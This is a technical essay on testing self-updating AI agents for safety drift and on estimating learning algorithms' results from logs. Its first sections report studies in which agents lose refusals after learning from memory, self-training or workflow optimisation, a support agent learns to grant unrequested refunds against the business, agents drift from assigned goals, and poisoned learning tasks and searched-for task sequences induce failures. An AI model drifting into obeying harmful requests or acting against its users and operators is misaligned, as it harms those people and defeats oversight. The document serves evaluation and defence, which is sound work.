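### Weights, memory, tools and workflows

Those agents changed only their memory, but in 2025 Shao and colleagues had tested changes to all four parts of the state. The coding agent whose refusals fell, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies that worked. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate only to 66.9%.

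The effect was even larger in a second memory experiment. The researchers wrote records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received, and gave them to seven models before a new request. No model acted unsafely without the records, but models that had them often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the user or the business, and the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%. The same instruction about references and rules lowered the rate to 51.4%.

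To test how changes to a model's weights affect safety, the researchers ran Absolute-Zero's self-training for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each. Every ten steps, they measured safety on a standard set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually, even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

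The tool experiment gave agents two similar tasks in a row. An agent might first write a tool that unpacks an archive, then face an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models and 25 such pairs, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. That figure doesn't isolate the risk added by reusing the tool, because an agent writing new code for the second task could make the same mistake.

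The workflow experiment did compare refusal rates before and after adaptation, and showed that twenty rounds of automatic optimisation for coding performance cut the rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless, since it only generated three answers and combined them. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

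The simulated service agent that learned to offer refunds nobody had asked for shows most clearly why snapshots matter. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. It behaved steadily up to round 50, so a test that stopped there would have passed it, but it collapsed at round 60. The logs show that between those rounds it refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating and drew a general lesson from this.

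### Do the results hold for later systems?

Shao and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to the agents on sale in late 2026, but several later experiments have found the same general pattern. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests than before. To check whether a longer prompt would have the same effect, the researchers also replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of equal length. The table gives the share of harmful browser requests that succeeded.

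| Model | Before learning | With learned experience | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues trace most of the increase to the content of the memories, which record how to complete tasks but almost never when to decline one. The longer prompt accounts for little of it. In simulated households, where the researchers tested the agents every 20 steps, safety worsened early and no model returned to its starting level. In runs beyond 800 steps, safety kept getting worse.

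The decline under self-training also recurred in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), where models from three families trained themselves for 500 steps under two different methods. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

Das and colleagues used newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, and let each agent revise its operating instructions, its handling of memory or its skills. In every combination of model and kind of update, they found safety failures that the same agent without updates avoided. The updated agents also completed more tasks in all but one combination, so an operator who tracked only task completion would usually have seen an improvement.

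Harmless experience did clear damage in Zhao's experiments, but it seems nearly safe in a study by Mao and colleagues. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, including Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, so the study was partly a test of deliberate poisoning, which is a matter for red-team exercises. In a new session with harmless tasks, the agents caused harm on 13.1% of them on average. When the researchers replaced the malicious learning tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%.

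The results probably differ because the studies used different probes. Zhao and colleagues asked their agents to do harmful things, while Mao and colleagues asked theirs to do ordinary work. Practice on harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request without making its ordinary work dangerous. The shop would need to probe its agent with both routine customer questions and requests for things customers should not get.

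### One run shows one future

Chance events can change how an adaptive agent behaves later. If the shop's assistant happens to word one refund generously and the customer leaves a good rating, the assistant draws on both when it rewrites its notes that night, and it starts the next day's conversations from the new notes. A second run with the same customers can therefore end with different notes. Because of this path dependence, a single simulated quarter shows only one of many possible quarters.

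In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much results varied between identical runs of web-browsing agents that save lessons from earlier tasks. They ran each experiment three times. The spread between runs was larger with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, and smaller in five. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed in success rate by 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with it. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but they are enough to show that many published gains from a single run could be luck.

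The order of tasks mattered more. A widely used set of browsing tasks runs from easy to hard by default, and in that order one memory method raised the agent's success rate by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be chance. When the tasks were shuffled, the same method left the agent 4.5 points worse than having no memory. The stored lessons included advice the agent couldn't follow, such as using a programming interface when it only had access to a browser.

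Al-Tawaha and colleagues had found that order was secondary. The difference probably comes from what the agents stored. An office assistant's memory fills mostly with messages that would have arrived anyway, whereas the browsing agents saved lessons from their own attempts, so an early failure changes both the lesson and later attempts. The shop's notes come from the assistant's own conversations and their ratings, so order will probably matter there too.

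The state an agent starts from also affects the results. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour low emissions. Starting fresh, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed. Some models that had been steady, including Qwen3-235B, strayed further from the goal, and most gave quite different results across ten repetitions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. If the shop installs a new model but keeps the old model's notes, a test that starts with blank notes will not cover the system the shop is about to run.

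How many runs are enough depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all 30-night runs of the support assistant go wrong at some point. The chance that $n$ independent runs include at least one bad one is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to at least 95% gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the shop needs 59 runs. A single run would miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 60% of the time. If one run in 100 goes wrong, the shop needs 299 runs.

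By the same calculation, 59 runs without a failure let the shop be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs go wrong, so almost one month in 20 could still be bad. This assumes that the probes notice every bad run. If they catch only 80% of them, a 5% failure rate will look like 4%, and the shop will need 74 clean runs for the same confidence.

Testers also have to define a bad run carefully. In *DoppelVet* (2026), agents went through ten rounds of self-updating with external monitoring and rollback switched off. About 30% of the runs became less safe at some point, but only about 8% were still less safe at the end. Checking only the final state would have missed roughly three quarters of the runs that went wrong. The risk $R_T$ defined earlier covers a bad state on any night, so the shop has to probe often enough to catch a rule that appears one night and disappears a week later.

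Full-size runs would be expensive. At 10,000 conversations a day, 59 runs of 30 nights come to 17.7 million conversations. Cutting each simulated day to 200 conversations reduces the total to 354,000, but it also changes the data the update rule receives. A complaint that arrives once in 10,000 conversations reaches the real program about once a day and the small simulation about once every 50 simulated days. The shop can add such complaints on purpose, as long as it stops treating the share of failed runs as an estimate of real risk.

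Snapshots save some of this work. When a run goes wrong, the tester can restart it 20 times from the last nightly snapshot before the failure. If most of the restarts also fail, the problem was probably already in the agent's notes, and reading them may reveal the rule responsible. If only one fails, the failure probably depended on an unlucky conversation after the snapshot.

### Choosing varied and unfavourable streams

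If all fifty-nine runs use the same conversations, they differ only in the models' random choices, and a clean result applies only to that set of customers. To estimate $R_T$, the shop has to draw a new stream of conversations for each run from the range of histories it expects. Even then, simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

A useful stream has to change earlier facts as well as add new ones. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) built streams around ten invented people, averaging 155 conversations for a simulated week, 615 for a month and 1,991 for a quarter. Over the quarter, 63% of the changes to what the agent should remember were additions, 18% were updates and 19% were deletions, while other conversations changed nothing. A program recorded the correct contents of memory before and after every conversation, so the researchers could score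 whether an answer included what was still true and left out what no longer was. The agents often reused outdated information, a failure that cannot occur in a stream that only adds facts. The shop could extend its return period from 30 to 60 days in the third simulated week and then check whether the old figure survives later rewrites.

Task completion is a poor measure of what a stream has done to memory. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, had agents help 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts, and varied only the memory system. The agents completed nearly every task even without memory. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from what the agents had stored, the score was only about 0.6 out of 1, and it was lower still when they saw only the few items that the system's own search returned. The shop should therefore read the notes in each snapshot as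 well as question the assistant, because a bad rule can stay in the notes for weeks before a customer asks a question that reveals it.

The timing of events within the stream also matters. When Mao and colleagues put the malicious tasks at the start of the learning period, agents caused harm on 40.7% of the ordinary tasks in that period, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came last. A bad lesson learned early can affect more of the remaining tasks. In the new session that followed, harm was similar for both orderings. For the shop, one stream could begin with a week of customers who reward generosity, and another could end with it. Others could include a sudden rush of complaints after a faulty delivery, or a slow shift in which slightly more customers each week argue until they get a refund.

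Nobody yet knows how long such runs must be. A run that starts without problems may still develop them later, and *Emergence World* (2026) lists whether early behaviour predicts later behaviour as an open problem for agents that run for weeks or months. The service agent that collapsed at round 60 showed no warning signs in its earlier test results. The simulated period should be at least as long as the time the shop plans to leave between full tests.

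Random streams may take a long time to produce a harmful sequence, so a tester can also search for one. Das and colleagues start with 12 candidate learning tasks and 12 candidate safety tests for each kind of behaviour. They keep five learning tasks that lead the agent to update itself and five safety tests that an agent without updates passes. A language model then rewrites each learning task up to five times to find a version that leads the updated agent to fail a safety test while the agent without updates still passes. The learning tasks must remain ordinary requests, with no instruction to do anything unsafe.

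The search shows that harmless-looking work can lead to a failure, and how. It cannot show how often this happens, because it selects tests that the agent without updates passed and the updated agent failed. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since an agent that fails a test one time in ten will usually pass it on a single try. Before comparing the two agents, the tester should rerun the discovered sequence many times for both, with new random choices each time. The shop can then report both the failure rate on ordinary streams and the unfavourable streams that reliably make the assistant fail.

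## Estimating a learning algorithm's results from old logs

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, but the shop already has records of real customers. Each record contains the complaint, the remedy the assistant offered and the customer's subsequent rating. It doesn't show how the same customer would have rated a different remedy. If the old assistant offered a voucher and tonight's candidate notes call for a refund, that record provides no direct evidence about the refund.

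Statisticians call this setting a contextual bandit. In each round the system receives a context $x$ (the complaint), picks an action $a$ (the remedy) from $K$ options and gets a reward $r$ for that action only (1 for a good rating, 0 otherwise). A policy is a rule that picks an action for each context. The logging policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one under test. A learning algorithm is harder to test than a fixed policy because its policy changes with every outcome it receives, so the tester has to reconstruct what it would have learned.

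### The replay algorithm

Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analyse a simple way to do this, which they call replay. It needs a log from a period when the system chose its actions at random, with equal chances. Suppose that the shop's assistant spends a few weeks answering each complaint with a random choice of refund, replacement, repair, voucher or apology, and that each conversation involves only this one choice. The tester then works through the log as follows:

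1. Start the algorithm with an empty history and a total reward of zero.
2. Take the next event from the log and give the algorithm only the context.
3. Let the algorithm choose an action, based on that context and its history so far.
4. If it chooses the logged action, reveal the logged reward, add it to the total and add the event to the algorithm's history.
5. If it chooses anything else, skip the event and leave the algorithm and the total unchanged.
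6. At the end of the log, divide the total by the number of matching events.

Four complaints are enough to see it work:

| Complaint | Logged remedy | Algorithm's choice | Logged rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | Voucher | Refund | Good | Skip |
| Broken mug | Replacement | Replacement | Good | Count and learn |
| Late parcel | Refund | Refund | Poor | Count and learn |
| Late parcel | Apology | Voucher | Good | Skip |

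The poor rating in the third row leads the algorithm to try a voucher for the next late parcel. The log has no rating for that choice, so the tester skips that complaint. The estimate after four complaints is one good rating out of two.

Skipping so many events doesn't distort the result, because the logged action was random. Whatever the algorithm chooses, the chance of a match is $1/K$, regardless of how difficult the customer is or how the customer would have rated the remedy. The matching events are therefore a fair sample of those the algorithm would have met in live use. The events must also be independent of each other, so that leaving one out doesn't change the next. Under these two conditions, Li and colleagues prove that every possible history of $T$ events has the same probability in replay as in live use.

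The proof covers algorithms that are still learning. After each match, the algorithm has the kind of history it would have gathered itself, with the same gaps, because it receives results only for the remedies it chose.

This method needs a lot of data. With $K$ remedies chosen uniformly at random, collecting $T$ matches takes $KT$ logged events on average, so 10,000 conversations a day with five remedies would yield about 2,000 usable ones. If 60% of those earned a good rating, the margin of error for a fixed policy would be about 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,200 matches, or almost five days of conversations with randomly chosen remedies.

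A longer log doesn't always give a better estimate of a learning algorithm's results. Li and colleagues construct an algorithm whose first observation, equivalent to a coin toss, commits it permanently to an action that always gives a reward of 1 or to one that always gives 0. Its average reward across runs is 0.5, but each run returns 0 or 1, however long it lasts. The shop should therefore split its log into separate stretches and replay the algorithm from the same starting state on each, for the same reason that it needed many simulated quarters.

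Simple statistical learning algorithms can be much steadier. Li and colleagues replayed three of them 100 times on random halves of one day's four million page visits. The typical variation was 2.4% of the mean for one algorithm and less than 1.5% for the other two. However, all the runs used data from the same day, and a language model that rewrites its own notes may vary far more.

### Replay against live results at Yahoo!

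Li and colleagues had an unusual chance to compare replay's estimates with real results. Yahoo! highlighted one news article at a time on its front page, from a pool of about 20, and picked the article at random for a small share of visitors. This gave them about 40 million events with randomly chosen articles from ten days in November 2009.

They first tested a policy that Yahoo! was using on other visitors over the same ten days. They took the article it had favoured in each five-minute period and replayed those choices on the random traffic. The click rate from replay was very close to the live rate on each day, and the error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of matches, as the theory predicts.

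The agreement depended on the researchers counting repeated views of an article by the same person as one view. Live visitors saw the favoured article repeatedly, whereas visitors in the random group saw a mixture, and people probably become less likely to click on something they have already ignored. Without this correction, the events would not have been independent in the way the proof requires.

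They then tested three learning algorithms, each with its own group of live visitors. One showed everybody the most popular article, one showed the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups, and one predicted clicks from each visitor's individual features. Yahoo!'s editors sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the logs did not record when. This changed the live click rates by an unknown factor each day, so the researchers compared ratios:

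$$\rho_A = \frac{\text{click rate of algorithm } A \text{ in replay}}{\text{click rate of algorithm } A \text{ in live use}}$$

If replay is accurate apart from the editors' interventions, $\rho$ should be the same for every algorithm on a given day, so plotting one algorithm's daily ratio against another's should give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for the first two algorithms over 16 days, and 1.113 for the first and the personalised one over 18 days.

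Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably, which seems right when the differences are large. With a slope of 1.113, the comparison could be off by about 10%, enough to reverse the order of two algorithms whose click rates differ by 5%. The live algorithms also learned from the same random traffic that the researchers replayed, so replay could match the live results more easily than it would for an algorithm that learns only from its own choices.

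### Time acceleration

During replay, an algorithm learns from only one event in $K$, while the dates in the log advance at their normal rate. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) call this effect time acceleration in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*. With five remedies to choose from, the algorithm gets only as much experience between changes as it would if the world changed five times as fast.

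This does no harm if the policy is fixed, or if conditions stay the same long enough for the algorithm to finish learning. But suppose a faulty kettle causes 200 complaints a day for one week, and an algorithm needs 400 examples to find the best remedy. In live use, it would find the remedy after two days and apply it for the other five. In replay, it would get only about 40 usable complaints a day, or 280 in the week, which is too few to find the remedy. The shop would wrongly conclude that the algorithm can't handle a new fault.

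A longer log doesn't help, because the following weeks contain different faults. It doesn't help with news either, because an article stays active for between a few hours and two days. The bias favours algorithms that learn quickly, even if slower ones would eventually learn something better. Nicol and colleagues think this is the most likely reason an algorithm that ignored all information about the visitor won a public contest judged by replay on Yahoo! data.

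For a tester looking for harmful drift, time acceleration is misleading in the other direction. Thirty days of logs contain 60,000 matching conversations, which is only six days' worth of live experience. If the shop's notes would turn bad after 20 days in use, the log would have to cover 100 days before replay could be expected to show it. The nightly rewrite is also hard to reproduce. If the shop runs it after each logged day, the rewriting program has only 2,000 conversations to work from, which is too few. If the shop waits for 10,000 matches, each replayed day combines conversations from five logged days.

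As a remedy, Nicol and colleagues propose enlarging the log by resampling. From $T$ records, the tester draws $K \times T$ at random, putting each record back after drawing it, and replays the algorithm on the enlarged log. About $T$ events then match, so the algorithm gets its normal amount of experience. The tester repeats this many times, takes the average as the estimate and uses the spread to judge how uncertain it is. Each record appears about $K$ times in an enlarged log, so the tester also adds a little random noise to the contexts to reduce the risk that the algorithm memorises individual records.

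In artificial data with ten news items, the error shrank much faster with resampling than with plain replay. A second test used real Yahoo! logs, divided into about 630 stretches during which the pool of articles stayed constant. Resampling was again more accurate. Plain replay tended to underestimate the click rate on short stretches because the algorithm had no time to learn. The reference values in this test came from replaying larger amounts of the same data, so the test is weaker evidence than a comparison with live visitors.

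Resampling restores the algorithm's pace but adds no information about customers. It also scrambles the order of events, so the tester has to choose stretches of the log in which conditions were stable. Stretches that are too long hide real changes, and ones that are too short make the estimates erratic. The mathematical guarantee covers only fixed policies. Adding noise to a context is easy when it is a list of numbers, such as age and past clicks, but nobody has shown what the equivalent would be for a written complaint.

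### Logs with unequal chances

Few businesses would let an assistant choose remedies purely at random. A more realistic log comes from an assistant that usually picks what it thinks best and occasionally tries something else. Such a log is still useful if it records the probability of each choice. Importance weighting uses those probabilities to correct the proportions:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

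Here $n$ is the number of logged events, and $x_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the context, action and reward of event $i$. The logging policy chose action $a_i$ in context $x_i$ with probability $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$, and the target policy would choose it with probability $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$. The result $\hat V_{\text{IW}}$ estimates the target policy's average reward. If the new assistant would take an action twice as often as the old one did, that action gets a weight of 2.

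Suppose that the old assistant offered a voucher with a probability of 5%, and that an assistant using the new notes would always offer one. Of 10,000 logged conversations, 500 ended with a voucher, and 350 of those earned a good rating. Each of the 500 has a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$ and the rest have a weight of 0, so the estimated share of good ratings under the new notes is $350 \times 20 / 10{,}000 = 0.70$. The large weights make this estimate unstable, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the old assistant had offered vouchers 20% of the time, the margin would have been 3.4 points.

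The alternative is to fit a model to the log that predicts the reward of every action, including those the assistant didn't take, and to average its predictions:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r(x_i, \pi), \qquad \hat r(x, \pi) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x)\, \hat r(x, a)$$

where $\hat r(x,a)$ is the predicted reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and $\hat r(x,\pi)$ is the prediction averaged over the target policy's choices. This direct method gives stable estimates, but they inherit every error in the model.

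Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \hat r(x_i, \pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)} \big( r_i - \hat r(x_i, a_i) \big) \right]$$

If the shop's model predicts a good rating for 60% of vouchers, it predicts 300 good ratings among the 500 logged ones. The log contains 350, so the correction is $20 \times 50 / 10{,}000 = 0.10$, and adding it to the predicted 0.60 again gives an estimate of 0.70. The margin of error is about 4 points instead of 7, because the large weights apply to the model's errors rather than to the full ratings.

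The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct on average if either the logged probabilities or the model is accurate. When the probabilities are accurate, the correction cancels the model's errors on average, and when the model is accurate, the corrections average zero whatever the weights. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if the model's predictions are 10 percentage points too high everywhere and the logged probabilities are off by 10%, the bias is about one point.

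When both methods used a skewed sample of real records to estimate how often people visited a website, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was on average 13.6% lower than that of importance weighting. It had less of an advantage on a log of web searches, where Dudík and colleagues estimated the known results of the policy that had produced the log. The direct method's estimate was 21% too high, importance weighting's was 0.5% too low and the doubly robust estimator's was 2.6% too low. They suspect that the recorded probabilities were slightly inaccurate and that the reward model was poor. The direct method's estimates varied least between subsets of the data, so a tester who judged the methods by consistency would have picked the least accurate one.

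### Learning algorithms on unequal logs

The formulas above assume a fixed target policy. To follow an algorithm that learns, the tester again has to decide which events enter its history, and simple matching is no longer fair because some logged actions are more common than others. A tester can restore the balance by accepting each event only with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; c\, \frac{\pi_t(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)$$

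where $\pi_t$ is the algorithm's policy after the $t-1$ events it has accepted so far, and $c$ is a constant. As long as the fraction never exceeds 1, the accepted events have the right proportions. The constant also equals the share of events that the tester can use. If the algorithm might always choose a remedy that the old assistant offered only 1% of the time, $c$ has to be 0.01, and a day's 10,000 conversations shrink to 100.

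Dudík and colleagues make two changes. They apply the doubly robust formula to every event, so that rejected events, which the algorithm doesn't learn from, still help to evaluate its current policy. They also raise $c$ until a chosen share $q$ of the events seen so far would break the limit. This lets the algorithm learn from more events, but adds some bias.

They tried this on an algorithm that sorted news articles into four categories and updated itself after every 15 articles, up to 300. The table shows how far off the estimates of the algorithm's error rate were, in percentage points.

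| Method | Typical error | Bias | Spread between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Strict acceptance, accepted events only | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| New method, $q = 0$ | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| New method, $q = 1\%$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| New method, $q = 5\%$ | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| New method, $q = 10\%$ | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Allowing a little bias halved the typical error, but at $q = 10\%$ the estimate was useless. A wrongly accepted event early in the run affects everything the algorithm learns afterwards, so the worst-case bias in the total reward grows with the square of the number of steps. Dudík and colleagues leave open how to choose $q$. A tester can try several values and distrust any at which the estimate changes suddenly.

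The new method can make much more of the data usable. Strict acceptance yielded only one complete run of 300 steps from the evaluation data and none of 500. *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) reports that, for a fixed policy on the web-search log, about 900 of 20,000 events were usable under strict acceptance and about 13,000 under the new method. The improvement comes from logs in which some actions were more likely to be chosen than others. If the shop logs five remedies with equal chances and the algorithm always settles on one, the new method still accepts only one conversation in five, and time acceleration remains.

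### Missing actions and unrecorded causes

Every method so far needs coverage, which means that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take:

$$\pi(a \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(a \mid x) > 0$$

If the old assistant never offered a refund on items over £100, the log cannot show how such refunds would turn out, but the estimators still produce a number. Importance weighting leaves the missing refunds out of the sum, which has the same effect as assuming they all earned poor ratings. The doubly robust estimator relies entirely on the model's predictions for them.

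Averaging the weights $\pi/\mu$ over a large log reveals many such gaps. The average should be about 1 if coverage is full and the probabilities are correct. If the new notes call for an uncovered refund in 10% of conversations, it falls to about 0.9. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of statistical guarantees for learning systems, recommends holding back deployment when this kind of check shows poor coverage.

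The shop can improve the log's coverage in advance by randomising a small share of its choices. If it picks a remedy at random in 5% of conversations, each remedy has at least a 1% chance of being chosen in every conversation, which yields about 100 random examples of each per day. It should exclude remedies that would be unacceptable for a particular complaint, such as only an apology for a dangerous appliance, even though the log then won't cover those cases.

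Coverage is much harder to get with free text, because an assistant's exact reply may never have occurred in the logs. The shop has to either group replies into a few types, such as the five remedies, or generate new replies to old conversations, which is a different method. Grouping ignores differences in wording, so a grudging refund and a gracious one count as the same action, though customers may rate them differently.

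A second problem arises when something that isn't in the log influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of the shop's customers are angry, and human supervisors, who can hear this on the phone, steer refunds towards them. The log doesn't record anger. In this example, a refund raises every customer's chance of giving a good rating by 10 points:

| Customers | Share who get a refund | Good ratings with a refund | Good ratings without one |
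|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Angry | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| All, as logged | 50% | 50% | 70% |

In the log, refunds appear to lower good ratings by 20 points. More conversations would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Weights calculated from the log would not correct it, because every customer appears in the log to have had the same 50% chance of a refund. Choosing truly at random who gets a refund prevents the problem, because the choice cannot depend on a customer's mood. Yahoo!'s forced articles were also an unrecorded cause, and the researchers could work around them only because the effect was roughly the same for every algorithm.

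### Long sequences

A real conversation usually involves more than one choice. Suppose the assistant picks one of five moves at each of ten turns, such as asking for a photo, apologising or offering a refund. If the logged moves were chosen uniformly at random, all ten would match the target policy's choices in one of every $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ conversations on average. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is one match every 2.7 years.

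Importance weighting has the same problem in another form. The weight of a whole conversation with $H$ turns is the product of the weights at each turn:

$$w = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid x_h)}{\mu(a_h \mid x_h)}$$

where $x_h$ is everything said up to turn $h$ and $a_h$ is the assistant's move there. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) call the result the curse of horizon. If the ratio at each turn can be as large as $C$, their bound on the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{C^H/n}$. With $C = 5$ and ten turns, this is hopeless. With $C = 1.1$, the product is at most 2.6 over ten turns, though it can reach 117 over fifty. Weighting whole conversations can therefore work for a slight revision of the old policy and fails for a substantially new one.

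Replay can follow a learning algorithm through thousands of choices because those choices concern separate customers. If the algorithm's choice differs from the logged one, the tester skips that record, and the next customer's complaint is unaffected. But within a conversation, the customer's second message answers the assistant's first, so after a mismatch the rest of the record belongs to a conversation that the new assistant would not have had. Conversations are also less independent when customers return or change their behaviour because of how the assistant treats them.

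Some methods avoid multiplying weights by using the situations that many sequences pass through. Jiang and Xie give the example of a system with a single state and two actions, where the state never changes. A moderate number of random actions reveals what each one earns, and any sequence is then easy to evaluate, yet importance weighting still needs exponentially many records. Fitted-Q evaluation uses this structure by learning a function $Q(x,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the target policy from then on. It satisfies

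$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid x')\, Q(x', a') \,\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $x'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the next action. The tester can estimate $Q$ from single steps, so the log has to cover the situations and actions that the new policy would meet but not their exact sequences.

The gain depends on having a description of the situation that contains everything affecting what happens next, and a model for $Q$ flexible enough to represent the answer at every stage of the calculation. For the shop, a short summary such as "late parcel, photo received, customer has asked twice" would recur often enough to learn from but might leave out the customer's tone. The shop could use the full text to keep every detail, but the same text would almost never recur.

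### Confidence intervals from real and simulated runs

Because real sequences run out so quickly, recent work adds simulated ones. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) fits a simulator to one half of the log, runs the target policy in it, and uses the other half to correct the average simulated result. For each real run in that second half, it subtracts the average result of simulated runs with the same starting point from the real run's weighted result. The average of these differences estimates the simulator's error. The design follows the doubly robust estimator, with a simulator in place of the reward model. The width of the confidence interval comes from the variation in both the simulated results and the differences.

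They tested this method on simulated stock control, simulated sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot and real hospital records. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 96% to 98% of trials. For a second method, which estimates the result from a single starting situation, the range was 92% to 98%. Each setting had only 25 or 50 trials, so all these figures are compatible with the 95% target.

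Pooling simulated and real runs without correction made the estimates look more precise than they were. In the sepsis test, the pooled interval was only 0.008 wide and missed the true value of −0.56. The corrected interval contained the true value but was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.58 using real data alone. For the hospital records, where the true value was 0.75, the corrected interval was also 1.19 wide, no narrower than without the simulator. An interval that wide reflects the uncertainty in the estimate, but it is rarely enough to decide whether to deploy a new policy.

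The intervals also depend on accurate logged probabilities. In the stock-control test, the logging policy chose each of 11 actions with a probability of about 9%. When Mandyam and colleagues misstated most of these probabilities by one percentage point, coverage fell from 96% to 90% for the first method and from 98% to 84% for the second. The shop should therefore record each probability when it makes the choice, since reconstructing it later could easily introduce an error of that size.

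### Estimating results under future conditions

Even a perfect estimate from last month's log describes last month. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, try to estimate a policy's value at a future time by relying on past periods that resemble it. For a target time $t'$, their estimator is

$$\hat V_{t'} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}[\phi(t_i) = \phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))} \cdot \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)} \big( r_i - \hat r(x_i, t_i, a_i) \big) + \hat r(x_i, t', \pi) \right]$$

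The function $\phi$ sorts times into categories such as weekdays or months, and $t_i$ is the time of event $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the event falls in the same category as the target time and 0 otherwise, and $p(\phi(t'))$ is that category's share of the log. The other symbols mean the same as in the doubly robust estimator, except that predictions now also depend on time. The correction uses only events from the matching category and scales them up to compensate for the events it leaves out.

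To forecast next December from one year of records, the shop could use last December's conversations, about a twelfth of the log. Matching by week would use conversations that resemble the target more closely, but would leave only about 70,000 per category. Finer categories reduce bias but increase random error, so Shimizu and colleagues estimate both from the log to choose how fine the categories should be.

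In artificial data with eight repeating seasons, the estimator estimated the next year's results much more accurately than methods that ignore time. When the seasons had little influence on rewards, it did about as well as the older methods. The test on real data was less conclusive. The researchers used a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou to train recommendation policies for the following month, with reward measured as the share of each video that people watched. Across ten runs, their best version scored 1.67, varying by about 0.6, and the best older method scored 1.48, varying by about 0.3, so the difference could be chance. The scores were also estimated from logs, because nobody showed the new recommendations to users.

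The method also relies on future conversations resembling those in the log. Last December's conversations can help the shop prepare for another Christmas rush, but they contain no complaints about a delivery company the shop hires in the spring.

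## Replaying real conversations and agent runs with a new model

Grouping free-text replies into five remedies lets the shop use its logs but discards the wording. To keep the wording, the shop can give the new version old conversations and have it write its own replies. No customer has rated those replies, so a grader has to judge them, for example by checking whether they offer a refund nobody requested. This method is therefore better at estimating how often a new version will misbehave than how much customers will like it.

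### Deployment Simulation

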